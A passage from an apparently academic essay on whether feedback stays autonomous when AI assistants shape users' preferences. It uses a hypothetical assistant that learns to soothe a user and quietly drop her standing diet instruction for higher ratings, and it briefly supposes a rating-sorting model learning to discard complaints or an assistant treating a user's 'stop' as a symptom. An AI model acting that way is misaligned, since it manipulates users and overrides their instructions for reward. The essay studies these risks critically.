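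But participants labelled the test scenes *after* the interview. If the language model had led them to adopt its own idea of respect, they would have labelled the scenes accordingly, and its accuracy would have risen. The study therefore can't show whether the model understood people better or made them easier to predict. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning participants different suggestions. If people's definitions then varied with the suggestions they got, the model would be supplying part of what it was meant to discover.

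Who interviewed Alice, and when, would matter a lot. In the fifth month, her own assistant might suggest that she consider how relaxed she has been feeling lately. As with any appeal to reflection, the assistant may already have shaped the standards she reflects with. That objection would apply less to an interview in the first week, run by a system that gained nothing from her approval.

### Five limits on how a person may change

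*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) proposes judging a system by what happens to a person's preferences over time. A trajectory τ records the state of the world, the person's preferences θ, her beliefs, the system's actions and the way it presents them, from the start to a final time T. The system tries to improve her well-being, as best it can estimate it, but may use only policies that satisfy five constraints. The paper offers a framework rather than an experiment and leaves the exact measures and thresholds open, so the verdicts on Alice below are only what the constraints would probably imply.

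| Constraint | What it limits | The soothed Alice in month five |
|---|---|---|
| Inner coherence | Conflict over time between her urges, goals, commitments and values | Probably passes, because soothing ended the conflict |
| Reflective endorsement | Her dissatisfaction when she looks back from time T | Passes, because she is content |
| Bounded influence | The gap between her preferences and those she would have had under a baseline policy | Fails if the limit is tight |
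| Epistemic integrity | Growth in factual errors that feed her preferences | Passes unless she now believes something false |
| Empowerment under uncertainty | Loss of future options while the system is unsure what she wants | Depends on whether her original request still counts as evidence |

The reflective-endorsement constraint is

$$D_{\text{refl}}(\tau;\, \theta_T) \leq \varepsilon_{\text{refl}}$$

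The left-hand side is high if the person would judge, by her preferences at time T, that some readily available change to the trajectory would have been better. The right-hand side is the amount of dissatisfaction the developer tolerates, say 2 on a scale from 0 to 10. Looking back from month five, the soothed Alice rates her dissatisfaction with the trajectory at 0, although in the first week she would have rated it at 9. If the assistant had instead kept refusing her requests for fast food, as she had asked, she might end up hungry and cross, with a dissatisfaction of 4. The assistant would then pass the test by breaking her instruction and fail it by following it. As with final reward, the system may have produced the preferences used to judge it.

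Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that the verdict depends on when someone asks. They say they chose a single date for simplicity, and that one could instead require endorsement over a window of time or count regret with a discount. They add that these choices need further investigation. A window that included Alice's third week would probably catch the soothing, while one that covered only the last month would not. But a window that went back to the start would let the tired Diana block the trainer's nudges.

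Their framework has a second answer, since a policy must satisfy all five constraints, and a system that manufactures approval may still break the limit on influence. The gap at time t is

$$\Delta_\theta(t) = d\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\theta_t],\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\big)$$

where π is the system's policy, π₀ is the baseline policy and d measures the distance between the average preferences under each. Kanwal and Tran cap both the gap at every step and the sum of the gaps. Suppose Alice's concern about her diet would have stayed at 80 out of 100, and soothing lowers it by 3 points a week for 20 weeks. They describe the cap on each step as a limit on the speed of change, and a speed limit of 5 points a week would let the soothing through. Their formula is stricter than that description. It measures how far she has moved in total, so the gap reaches 6 in the second week and breaks the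 cap.

The formula therefore detects gradual influence, but it penalises honest persuasion more. If the persuaded Alice drops from 80 to 20 in the first week, after talking to her doctor, her gap is 60 in each of the 20 weeks and the sum is 1,200, compared with 630 for the soothed Alice. The formula can also miss influence altogether, because it compares averages. An assistant that pushed people towards one extreme or the other with equal probability would leave the average unchanged.

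Inner coherence can also favour the wrong assistant. Kanwal and Tran give the sensible example of a man who works longer hours to support his family until the hours harm them. He might restore coherence by changing his plans. Alice wanted a burger but also wanted to stick to her diet, and an assistant could end that conflict by helping her do either. Soothing her removes the conflict that a reminder of her diet would prolong.

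Kanwal and Tran don't claim that their constraints are the only correct ones. They say that a baseline without intervention is good for limiting manipulation but inadequate when someone's preferences already reflect addiction or discrimination. Ruth's belief that women who left school at sixteen shouldn't handle money might be such a case. They also say that in education the right comparison might be a human tutor.

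### Telling people about the influence

Colburn's condition is that a preference could survive the person's learning what explains it, and disclosure gives the person that explanation. To be useful, it would have to be specific. In the third week, for example, Alice's assistant might tell her that she had mentioned her health eleven times since they began and that it had changed the subject nine times. She could then object, or say that she was grateful for the distraction.

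A general warning is much easier to provide but probably protects people much less. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, flattery swayed people about as much when they believed it came from AI as when they didn't. A warning can also mislead. *Generative Engine Optimization Creates Underexamined Risks* (2026), on commercial influence over AI search answers, reports the objection that labelling an answer as sponsored lowers trust in ways only weakly connected to whether the answer is true. It replies that developers should disclose influence only where the signs are unambiguous, such as a sponsorship marker. That makes sense for adverts, but Alice's assistant had no sponsor, and none of the kind replies it gave her was an unambiguous sign of influence on its own.

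Disclosure may also come after the person has stopped minding the influence. Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Situating Vulnerability*, argue that an assistant can influence people through framing, timing and gentle repetition without saying anything false, and that people won't defend themselves against influence that doesn't feel like pressure. A user who has gradually handed over her judgement to an assistant may be entirely satisfied. They conclude that her consent is not evidence of autonomy and that disclosure is not enough. Ruth fits their description, since she saw the whole pattern and was pleased with it.

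Xu and colleagues propose that the assistant show people their alternatives, support their reasoning instead of supplying conclusions, and never present a recommendation as the caring option. They also want to limit reassurance, because they think unlimited reassurance relieves anxiety for a while but makes people need more of it. These proposals rest on ethical argument rather than trial results. Alice stopped asking for reassurance, so an assistant that watched only for growing demand would have mistaken this for recovery.

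### Correcting what a system has inferred

*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues that users should be able to view, correct and delete the preferences a system has learned about them, reset the whole profile, or enter preferences that override the inferred ones. These controls serve Dworkin's later condition that a person can change her preferences and make the changed ones effective.

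Suppose Alice opens her profile in the third week and reads "prefers not to discuss her health". She knows this is false, so she deletes it and writes "remind me about my diet even when I grumble", and the assistant follows her entry from then on. If she first looked in the fifth month instead, the original line would be true and she would find nothing to correct. Inspection lets people find mistakes in their profiles, but it doesn't show them that they have changed. A profile could help them notice changes by dating each entry, keeping the evidence for it, and displaying it beside any conflicting statements the user made earlier.

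Some influence would never appear in a profile. If a developer has used thousands of users' ratings to train a model to be soothing, no entry under Alice's name records it. *Generative Engine Optimization Creates Underexamined Risks* describes a similar problem with search, where citations let readers check the sources behind an answer but not the sources that the system filtered out before writing it. Alice can dispute what her assistant told her about food, but she would have difficulty disputing which subjects it steered her away from.

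### Leaving and going back

An easy exit helps meet both Ammann's test of whether a person can correct the course of a change and Oshana's requirement that she can leave without serious loss. Xu and colleagues would forbid an assistant from penalising users for disengaging, which rules out a companion app that acts upset when its user logs off. Ruth would also need a way to export her records.

Returning to earlier preferences is harder than leaving an assistant, because resetting a profile does not undo changes in the user. If the soothed Alice wipes her profile in month five, the assistant starts again with no information about her, but she still rates the relaxed suggestions highly, so it soon builds the same profile. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* describes a simulation in which a small model had largely adapted to a user's taste after 50 exchanges, which might take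 a busy user a week or two.

A break from the assistant is more promising than a reset because it lets other influences act on the person. A developer could offer users a month with a plainer version and then let them choose which to keep. But users may decline the offer. In the British trial of relationship-seeking assistants, participants became more reluctant to part with the assistant even while enjoying it less. People may find it hard to leave even when leaving takes one click, so breaks would protect them better if the developer scheduled them from the start.

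### Instructions about one's own future preferences

People also have preferences about how their preferences may change. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* gives the example that many users would rather not be trapped in a filter bubble, and suggests that systems could learn such meta-preferences alongside ordinary ones. The survey *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) found that 18% of respondents opposed AI that advances a position and tries to influence users. Some said they wanted to "make their own decision" and others worried about bias. Respondents sometimes attached conditions, such as "unless expressly requested", that a choice between two answers cannot record.

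Alice's request that the assistant refuse her was a simple instruction of this kind. It told the assistant what to do when her appetite came back, but not what to do if she changed her mind for a good reason. She could have added that the assistant may change her mind with evidence she can check with her doctor, that it may not distract her, and that it should show her this message and ask if she seems to be dropping the plan. If she had been persuaded, she would read the message and cancel the plan knowingly, which is all that Graff asks of someone who gives up a decision. If she had only been soothed, the message would make her face a decision she had neglected.

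This combines two of Christman's requirements, since she approves of a process in advance and attends to it as it happens. But if the assistant waits until month five to show her the message, she may shrug it off. If training still rewards her satisfaction, the assistant may learn to deliver the reminder in a tone that invites her to dismiss it. A person who tells an assistant at twenty never to let her lose her faith might also bitterly resent the instruction at forty, so she needs a way to revoke it. Requiring her to wait a few days, with the original message in front of her, would make her less likely to revoke it on a whim.

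It also matters who writes the instructions. Most people would probably accept the company's default, and a default that allowed "helpful personalisation" would allow almost anything.

### Earlier records and independent collectors

Before people use a product, its developer could record what they want, then compare their later feedback with that record. Christman's test needs such a record, and researchers already make them, as Ibrahim and colleagues did before their trial of sycophantic assistants. That trial tested the record as a research tool. It provides no evidence about whether using such records to decide which ratings a company should train on would protect anyone.

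One difficulty in the trial was that its early and late questions didn't quite match. A company would face this problem on a larger scale, because it can't know in advance which of a user's preferences its product will change. The wording of its questions will also affect the answers it records. Kanwal and Tran point to the well-known finding that people favour a medical treatment more when they hear how many patients survive than when they hear how many die, although the numbers are equivalent. If Alice's first questionnaire had included a question about "enjoying food without guilt", her recorded preferences might have been rather different.

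An independent body, rather than the developer, could also collect the feedback. It might interview a random sample of users by phone, with the assistant closed, and ask the same questions of similar people who had never used it. The company would receive only the combined results. Users would have less reason to be polite, and the company couldn't choose questions that made its product look good. Westlund's condition would also be easier to check, because a user on the phone has to give her own reasons.

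Chatbot Arena, a public website that began as a university project in 2023, already does part of this work independently of developers. Visitors compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. However, the site is designed to rank models, not to detect influence. Visitors may have acquired their tastes from the assistants they use at home, and an independent interviewer would record those tastes just as the company would, even though the developer's interests would not affect the measurement. To learn whether the assistant changed what people want, the interviewer would still need a record of their earlier preferences or a comparison with people who never used it.

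### The EU's ban on manipulation

These safeguards are voluntary unless a law requires them. The closest rule is Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act, whose ban on manipulative AI has applied since 2 February 2025. Companies that break it risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The ban covers a practice only if it meets several conditions at once.

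| Condition | The soothed Alice |
|---|---|
| The system uses subliminal techniques or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive" ones | Doubtful, since she could read every reply and none was false |
| The aim or the effect is to distort behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing someone's ability to make an informed decision | Arguable, since the assistant kept her from thinking about the decision |
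| The person takes a decision that she would not otherwise have taken | Probably, though proving it requires an estimate of what she would have done alone |
| This causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to | Depends on how much her diet affects her illness |

Good intentions would not be a defence for the company, because the second condition covers effects as well as aims, and under a recital to the Act nobody need have intended the harm. The word "purposefully" is a larger obstacle to a case against the company, which would argue that nobody designed the assistant to change the subject. But the assistant learned to do so because it raised her satisfaction, and the European Commission accepted in its February 2025 guidelines that a system can learn manipulative techniques in training without its provider intending it.

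A second ban in the same article covers systems that exploit someone's vulnerability due to age, disability or social or economic situation. If Alice's illness counts as a disability, this ban might fit her case better, because it doesn't require a manipulative technique. The threshold of significant harm is the same.

That threshold leaves out most cases where feedback might not be autonomous. If an assistant covertly leads a million people to prefer flattery, each of them may suffer no significant harm, but their ratings will still mislead whoever trains on them. The threshold is reasonable for a ban backed by large fines, since a law against every unnoticed influence would cover most advertising. But a developer can comply with the Act and still collect feedback that may not be autonomous.

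### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

Developers' own rules have no such threshold. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public document describing how the company wants its models to behave, included a commitment not to allow them to be used for targeted or large-scale manipulation or for "undermining human autonomy". This commitment seems aimed at propagandists rather than at an assistant that is too kind.

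OpenAI replaced that edition in stages and announced the current one on 29 October 2026 in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. That version is organised around five values, including human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

The new guidance on memory is more relevant to Alice's case. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) describes an example in which a model helps someone compare job offers. The model may rely on priorities the person mentioned earlier, such as predictable hours, as long as it makes the assumption visible and lets her correct it. An assistant that followed this example would tell Alice that it was still planning meals around the diet she had asked for, and ask whether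 she still wanted it. The model also must not infer that someone wants a particular point of view merely from what it thinks she would like to hear. That would rule out telling Alice that her diet hardly matters because she hopes to hear it, but it is less clear that it rules out changing the subject.

Another change could work against Alice. OpenAI removed most of its detailed style rules, arguing that models should adapt to each user, and Infobae reports that the company treats a user's feedback and context as the evidence of what they prefer. This is sensible for most matters of style, but a soothing manner is partly a matter of style too, so Alice's top ratings would count as evidence that she wants more of it.

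Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the new text similar to the old in philosophy and practice. He complains that many of the new examples have answers that are obvious for several reasons at once, and so teach a model little about difficult cases. Alice's case is difficult because kindness, her current wishes and her original request support different responses. OpenAI says that its models do not yet fully behave as the document describes.

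Under the version of *Claude's constitution* that Anthropic published in January 2026, Claude should not influence people by exploiting psychological weaknesses or bypassing their rational agency. Mowshowitz, in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, lists being non-manipulative as one of the constitution's components of honesty. If Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone, it should take that as a sign that something has probably gone wrong. Under the constitution, people's reliance on Claude is also acceptable only if they would endorse it on reflection.

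The disclosure test is close to Colburn's condition and probably comes closest of these rules to covering Alice. An assistant could hardly be comfortable telling her, "I keep changing the subject because you asked me to hold you to your diet and you're happier when I don't," but it could easily be comfortable saying, on a single evening, that she sounded tired and it thought she might like to talk about something else. Whether the test detects the influence therefore depends on how much of the five months the model can see when it applies the test. The result of the appeal to reflection, like that of Kanwal and Tran's measure, depends on when someone asks her.

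## What should developers do with feedback that may not be autonomous?

No safeguard will catch every influence, so developers will collect some ratings like the soothed Alice's, which are sincere and uncoerced but may not express a preference of her own. A developer could train on such ratings, discount them, or ask her more questions. The right choice depends partly on why the developer wanted the ratings.

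### What the ratings are for

Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles that annotators can have.

In the *extension* role, annotators judge cases that the designers have no time to judge. If the designers disagree with a label, they can overrule it. Ouyang and colleagues used annotators this way for InstructGPT, and chose contractors partly for their agreement with the researchers' own judgements.

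In the *evidence* role, annotators give designers independent grounds for believing something, and designers would be irrational to ignore those grounds just because they expected a different answer. The evidence can concern a fact, such as whether a dose of medicine is correct, or a community's views, such as whether people find a song lyric offensive.

In the *authority* role, annotators' judgements give the designers a reason to act because of who the annotators are, whether or not they are likely to be right. A single annotator lacks this authority, but a group can acquire it if its members are a random or representative sample of the public and the developer agrees to accept their decisions. Coyne compares such a group to a "mini-legislature" and thinks this role suits politically controversial questions, such as whether a model should take a stance on who won an election.

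Coyne is concerned with annotators who judge on behalf of a company or a public. Users also have authority over their own affairs, and they don't need to represent anyone to have it. For example, Alice may decide what she has for dinner even if nobody else would choose the same meal.

### How lost autonomy damages each role

A loss of autonomy does the least damage when feedback plays the extension role. If a contractor has come to like flattery from using a chatbot at home, his labels will stop matching the designers' labels, and they can correct him. This check fails only if the designers have acquired the same taste.

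When developers use feedback as evidence, shaped preferences make it less reliable. Suppose 101 annotators each have a 60% chance of judging correctly whether warm comments help people write better. If they judge independently, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. If they all got their opinion from the same assistant, they will be right or wrong together, and the majority will be right only 60% of the time. Hiring another thousand annotators who got their opinion from that assistant wouldn't help.

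However, the damage depends on what the developer uses the ratings to show. Alice's top marks are accurate evidence of what she likes now, so a company predicting how many subscribers will renew should count them in full. But they are poor evidence that the soothing was good for her, or that she would have wanted it without the assistant's influence.

In the authority role, annotators are supposed to decide, but a company that has shaped their preferences may really be deciding for them. Suppose a company asks a representative panel how assistants should respond to worries about health, and most of the panel have used its soothing assistant for years. Even if the panel matches the population perfectly, the company has already influenced its votes. Coyne argues that annotators can't have authority if the designers select them for agreement or override them when they disagree, because either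 practice destroys their independence. Shaping their preferences in advance would also destroy it, but less visibly. Coyne also warns of "responsibility laundering", where a company appears to hand over decisions that it has largely kept for itself, as this one could by telling critics that the public had asked for soothing answers.

If a company's AI system has shaped a panel's preferences, the panel has a weaker claim to speak for the public. That doesn't mean the company should decide instead, because its own claim is no better.

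### Alice's commitments and her last word

Enoch (2017) distinguishes two values that the word "autonomy" covers. *Nonalienation* means that what happens to a person accords with her own deep commitments. *Sovereignty* means that she makes the final decision. The two usually go together, but not always. A policy that a government imposes without a citizen's agreement may infringe her sovereignty even if it fits her principles perfectly and so doesn't alienate her. Similarly, a weak-willed smoker may live closer to his own values if a friend hides his cigarettes, but the friend has taken a decision away from him.

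In month five, Alice asks for a burger and doesn't want to discuss her health. If the assistant ignores this request, it protects the commitment she made at the start but denies her the final say. If it does as she asks, she has the final say, but the preference she acts on may not be her own.

When she told the assistant to refuse her later, she used her sovereignty to bind her future self. An assistant that refuses her the burger therefore follows one of her decisions and ignores another. The refusal also restricts her fairly little as long as she can order the burger herself, which she might not be able to do if the assistant controlled her bank card.

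In his later article on adaptive preferences, Enoch reaches a conclusion he calls dangerous. To the extent that injustice has shaped a preference, the usual autonomy-based reason for not interfering with it weakens and may disappear. But he adds that a lack of autonomy is not in itself a reason to interfere, that interventions take resources and often fail, and that outsiders find it hard to tell how someone formed a preference. Ignoring a person's choice also seems to violate her sovereignty, even when the choice fails to express her commitments. Enoch leaves for later work how much weight sovereignty has in such cases, which is what a developer would most like to know.

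### Counting the feedback in full

The simplest policy is to treat Alice's ratings like anyone else's. It spares the developer from judging whose preferences are authentic, and it treats users equally. Its defenders can also argue that satisfying users makes them better off.

Economists make an argument of this kind about markets. Under the first fundamental theorem of welfare economics, a competitive market that meets certain conditions reaches a *Pareto efficient* outcome, meaning that nobody could be made better off without making someone else worse off. Suppose another feasible way of sharing out goods would make Alice better off and nobody worse off. Alice's new share must cost more than her current one, or she would have bought it already. For a similar reason, nobody else's new share can cost less than their current one. The new arrangement would therefore cost more in total than the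 present one, which is impossible because no feasible arrangement is worth more than the present one at market prices.

The proof assumes that people choose what is best for them out of what they can afford. *Post-AGI Economies* (Perrier, 2026) restates the theorem for economies with advanced AI and adds conditions that economists usually leave unstated. One is that nobody can manipulate another person's autonomy, beliefs or the way they form preferences unless prices compensate for the effect or institutions govern it. Perrier's example is a company that sells a service cheaply while using technology that changes what its customers want. The market may clear and every customer may be content, but the price leaves out the effect on their preferences. Taxes, liability or regulation could restore the condition.

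If the condition fails, we lose the guarantee of efficiency, but we haven't shown that anyone is worse off. Alice might be happier and no less healthy, but the company can't infer this from her satisfaction. Ruan (2026) raises the same concern about preferences revealed by choices in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, since a system can become very good at satisfying wants it helped create.

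Perrier also makes the stronger claim that satisfying an induced preference is not equivalent in welfare to satisfying one that a person formed herself. Enoch gives a reason to doubt this: if preferences are like itches, their history doesn't matter, because an itch gives you a reason to scratch it wherever it came from. One could reply that preferences are responses to reasons, but Enoch thinks that anyone who accepts this has less motive to base welfare on preferences at all. He thinks instead that shaping one's own life is good in itself, and that a choice lacks this good when it comes from a preference shaped by injustice. On this view, Alice may enjoy her burger as much as anyone and still lack this good, which a satisfaction score can't measure.

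Whichever of them is right, developers can reasonably count the feedback in full when predicting sales or deciding minor matters of style. For claims about what is good for users, they need other evidence, such as whether Alice's illness has got worse.

### Giving it less weight

Because autonomy comes in degrees, a developer might give a doubtful rating half the usual weight. Take the man whose choice of warm comments on his drafts rose from 27% to 73%. If the developer has equal numbers of comparisons from the two periods and halves the weight of the later ones, the weighted share of warm choices is

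$$\frac{0.27 + 0.5 \times 0.73}{1.5} \approx 0.42$$

The fitted reward difference between warm and blunt comments is then about −0.31, compared with −1 in the early period and +1 in the later one. The model would assign him a mild preference for bluntness that he never had.

If all the comparisons came from the later period, halving their weight would change nothing, because 73% of them would still favour warm comments. Discounting helps only if the developer also has feedback that the system has influenced less, for instance from people who have never used the product.

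When feedback is evidence, giving less weight to an unreliable source is standard statistical practice. It is harder to justify when feedback carries authority, because giving someone's feedback less weight is then like counting their vote as half a vote, which insults them. Khader's objection to demanding theories of autonomy suggests that the insult would often fall on people whom others already ignore. It is fairer to discount answers to particular questions than to discount particular people. Alice's approval of how the assistant handled her worries is in doubt, but she can still judge whether its recipes worked.

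### Consulting the earlier Alice

A developer could instead use the standards Alice had before the assistant influenced her. Her original request is evidence of what she wanted, but she didn't say what to do if she changed her mind, so the developer has to guess what she would have said.

In a 2017 article, Enoch examines the moral force of such guesses. Doctors who give an unconscious patient a blood transfusion may rely on the fact that she would have agreed if she were awake. Even when hypothetical consent can't make an act permissible, it may make the act less wrong. Enoch compares this to actual consent in boxing, where someone who thinks the sport is immoral may still think punching a person who agreed to fight is less wrong than punching a stranger.

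Enoch also proposes a test: something hypothetical can replace something real only if it serves the purpose for which we wanted the real thing. Hypothetical water fails because it can't quench thirst. By this test, a guess about what the earlier Alice would have said can help a developer find out what her commitments were, but it can't give her earlier self final authority. Unlike the unconscious patient, Alice can answer for herself. A conflict with her earlier standards is therefore a good reason to ask her about it, but not to decide for her.

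### Asking Alice again

The developer could describe the pattern to Alice, show her the original request and ask what she wants now. This respects both values, since she makes the final decision with her earlier commitment in front of her. If she then endorses the preference with her "eyes wide open", it may become her own, though Enoch suggests that her motives for endorsing it must not have the same defect. If she approves of having been soothed only because the assistant taught her that worrying is a form of self-punishment, her approval doesn't make the preference her own.

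Someone other than the assistant should therefore ask her. A company can't do this for every habit every user picks up, but it could when a change affects something the user once said was important.

If Alice says that she would rather have been reminded, the developer should change how the assistant treats her and stop counting her old ratings as approval. If she considers the pattern carefully and is glad of it, there is much less reason to doubt her ratings. If she is indifferent, the decision is harder. The assistant can then do as she asks, while the developer leaves her rating out of the evidence that soothing is good for people, because training the next model on her approval would affect many people besides her.

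### Standards for a good assistant

A developer could also stop trying to align AI systems with preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recommend this, partly because it is unclear what it means to align a system with a person once her preferences have changed. They would instead align each system with standards appropriate to its social role. A system with a narrow task would follow criteria for that task, while a general assistant would follow the ideal of a good assistant. Everyone with a relevant stake would negotiate these standards.

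People would still give feedback, but they would answer different questions. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that current methods confuse judgements about a particular norm with people's overall preferences. A developer could ask reviewers whether the assistant followed Alice's standing instruction and, if it stopped, whether it told her. Someone who had read all five months of conversation could answer "no" to both questions without an opinion about burgers, and the answers would be the same however content Alice was.

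Who writes the standards matters a great deal. OpenAI and Anthropic currently publish their own. Coyne describes an alternative called Collective Constitutional AI, in which an outside body, chosen perhaps for being representative, writes the principles and a language model applies them. But the body's members will probably have used assistants too. People who have used soothing assistants for ten years may sincerely believe that a good assistant is soothing. Members may also ask an assistant to summarise the proposals and draft their comments, giving it another chance to influence the result.

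Written standards are still easier to protect from this influence than ratings are. Anyone can read and criticise them before a system is released. People who don't use the product can take part, including doctors who treat its users and relatives who live with them. Negotiators can also compare a proposal with standards that are older than AI. A dietitian who had promised to hold a patient to a diet would not quietly drop the subject because the patient was happier that way. (Older standards can be bad, of course. Doctors long thought it kind to hide a fatal diagnosis.)

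Wright (2023), in *Humanity Compatible*, keeps the focus on the individual user but wants AI systems to model her differently. Wright is responding to the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who proposed that AI systems learn people's objectives from what they say and do while remaining uncertain what those objectives are. Russell understands those objectives as the satisfaction of preferences. Wright thinks a system should instead interpret behaviour as an attempt to act autonomously in Immanuel Kant's sense. Kantian autonomy is more demanding than the kind Enoch discusses, because it involves the capacity to act out of respect for moral law.

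Wright considers someone who refuses a treatment he needs because he fears the pain. A system that satisfies preferences might conclude that he "really" wants the treatment, since it serves his overall good, and then force or manipulate him into having it. A Kantian system would assume that he wants to be happy and that the treatment would help, but it would not assume that he has chosen the treatment. It would respect his refusal first and then help him overcome his fear.

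In Alice's case, this would stop an assistant from insisting that she really wants a salad, or from soothing her to get a better rating. It is less useful for deciding which of her choices to respect, because she chose both the diet and the burger, and the assistant influenced her in between. A developer would also need to infer people's ends from their behaviour, which is at least as difficult as inferring their preferences.

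But one clear advantage of the Kantian view is that Alice's right to decide for herself doesn't depend on how she came to like fast food. Wright bases people's moral and legal rights on a capacity they have as rational beings, and an assistant that changes someone's taste doesn't remove that capacity.

### Dismissing users who complain

Suppose the company updates Alice's assistant so that it raises difficult subjects again, and thousands of users object. The company could reply that an earlier version had led them to prefer being soothed, so these complaints are not really their own. This might be true of many of the complaints. But the company could give the same answer to almost any complaint from long-term users, who know the product best. It would have the same conflict of interest as in Ruth's case, since every complaint it dismissed would save it trouble.

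Doubting only the complaints would also make the product look better. If 800 users praise the update and 200 complain, the approval rate is 80%. If the company decides that half the complaints are not autonomous and drops them, approval rises to 89%. If it also dropped half the praise for the same reason, approval would still be 80%. A company that questions complaints should question praise at least as strictly, because praise is usually what it trained the system to obtain.

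This could happen without anyone at the company intending it. If a developer used an AI model to sort autonomous ratings from non-autonomous ones, and also rewarded that model for raising approval, training would favour marking complaints as non-autonomous. An assistant that acts on its own could do more direct harm. If it treated a user's "stop" as a symptom of her fear, she could not correct it, because it would treat any further protest as another symptom.

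Enoch considers the objection that calling someone's preference non-autonomous insults her. He replies that the fault lies in her situation and not in her, and that whether the claim is true is separate from whether anyone should announce it. This reply is enough to defend a philosopher who only makes the claim, but a company that drops a complaint on those grounds has already acted on its judgement, even if it never announces it.

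Enoch also warns that a non-autonomous preference can be hard to distinguish from a sensible choice among bad options. A man who protests when a companion app becomes colder may do so because the app has made him dependent on it, or because he has nobody else to talk to. If the app is the best option he has, taking it away harms him, even if he should have had better ones.

Complaints should therefore count in full, even when the developer doubts the preferences behind them. Some contain facts the company can check, such as Ruth's report that the assistant booked two families into one room. And when a user asks the assistant to stop, or wants to cancel, the decision is hers to make, however she formed her preferences.

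### Limiting the company without overriding the user

One of Enoch's examples suggests how a finding of non-autonomy could restrict a company without giving it power over anyone. Suppose someone lies to a musician about her prospects, and because of the lie she comes to prefer philosophy and lets you take her instruments. Enoch thinks her consent may not have its full force, even if you weren't the one who lied, so you may not have permission to take them. But the lie doesn't entitle you to make her go back to music.

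In the same way, a company that has shaped Alice's approval should lose the benefits of that approval without gaining any right to act against her wishes.

| Decision | How the company should treat Alice's present preference |
|---|---|
| Whether to order the burger after reminding her of her diet | Follow it if she knowingly drops her original request |
| Whether to train the next model to soothe people | Don't rely on it without other evidence |
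| Whether to claim that the product makes users better off | Don't rely on it |
| Whether to act on a complaint, a request to stop or a cancellation | Take it at full value |

Enoch's distinction between interfering with a choice and accommodating it also supports this policy. People often have a reason to help a friend with a somewhat unwise project because it is his project. Enoch finds it obvious that this reason is weaker if injustice shaped the friend's decision, but less obvious that the reason not to stop him is weaker too. Training a model to satisfy a preference accommodates that preference, so a developer can decline to do it without interfering with anyone.

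The line between the two can be hard to draw in practice. If the company removes the soothing manner from every model, Alice can't have it even when she knowingly asks for it. The company could instead stop rewarding that manner by default and still provide it on request. Leaving out long-term users' ratings isn't neutral either, because the tastes of new users and paid annotators will then have more influence on the next model. It would be better to seek other evidence from those long-term users, for example by asking about their earlier commitments, than to exclude them.

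This policy is also stricter than Enoch's view. He allows that a preference's lack of autonomy can remove one of the usual objections to interfering when there are good independent reasons to interfere. Suppose an assistant has talked a diabetic user out of taking insulin. Someone should probably intervene because the user's life is in danger. It may also matter whether the assistant produced the user's preference, but the company that built the assistant has a stake in the answer and seldom knows enough about the user to give one. A doctor, or someone else with no stake in the product, should decide whether to go further than a warning.
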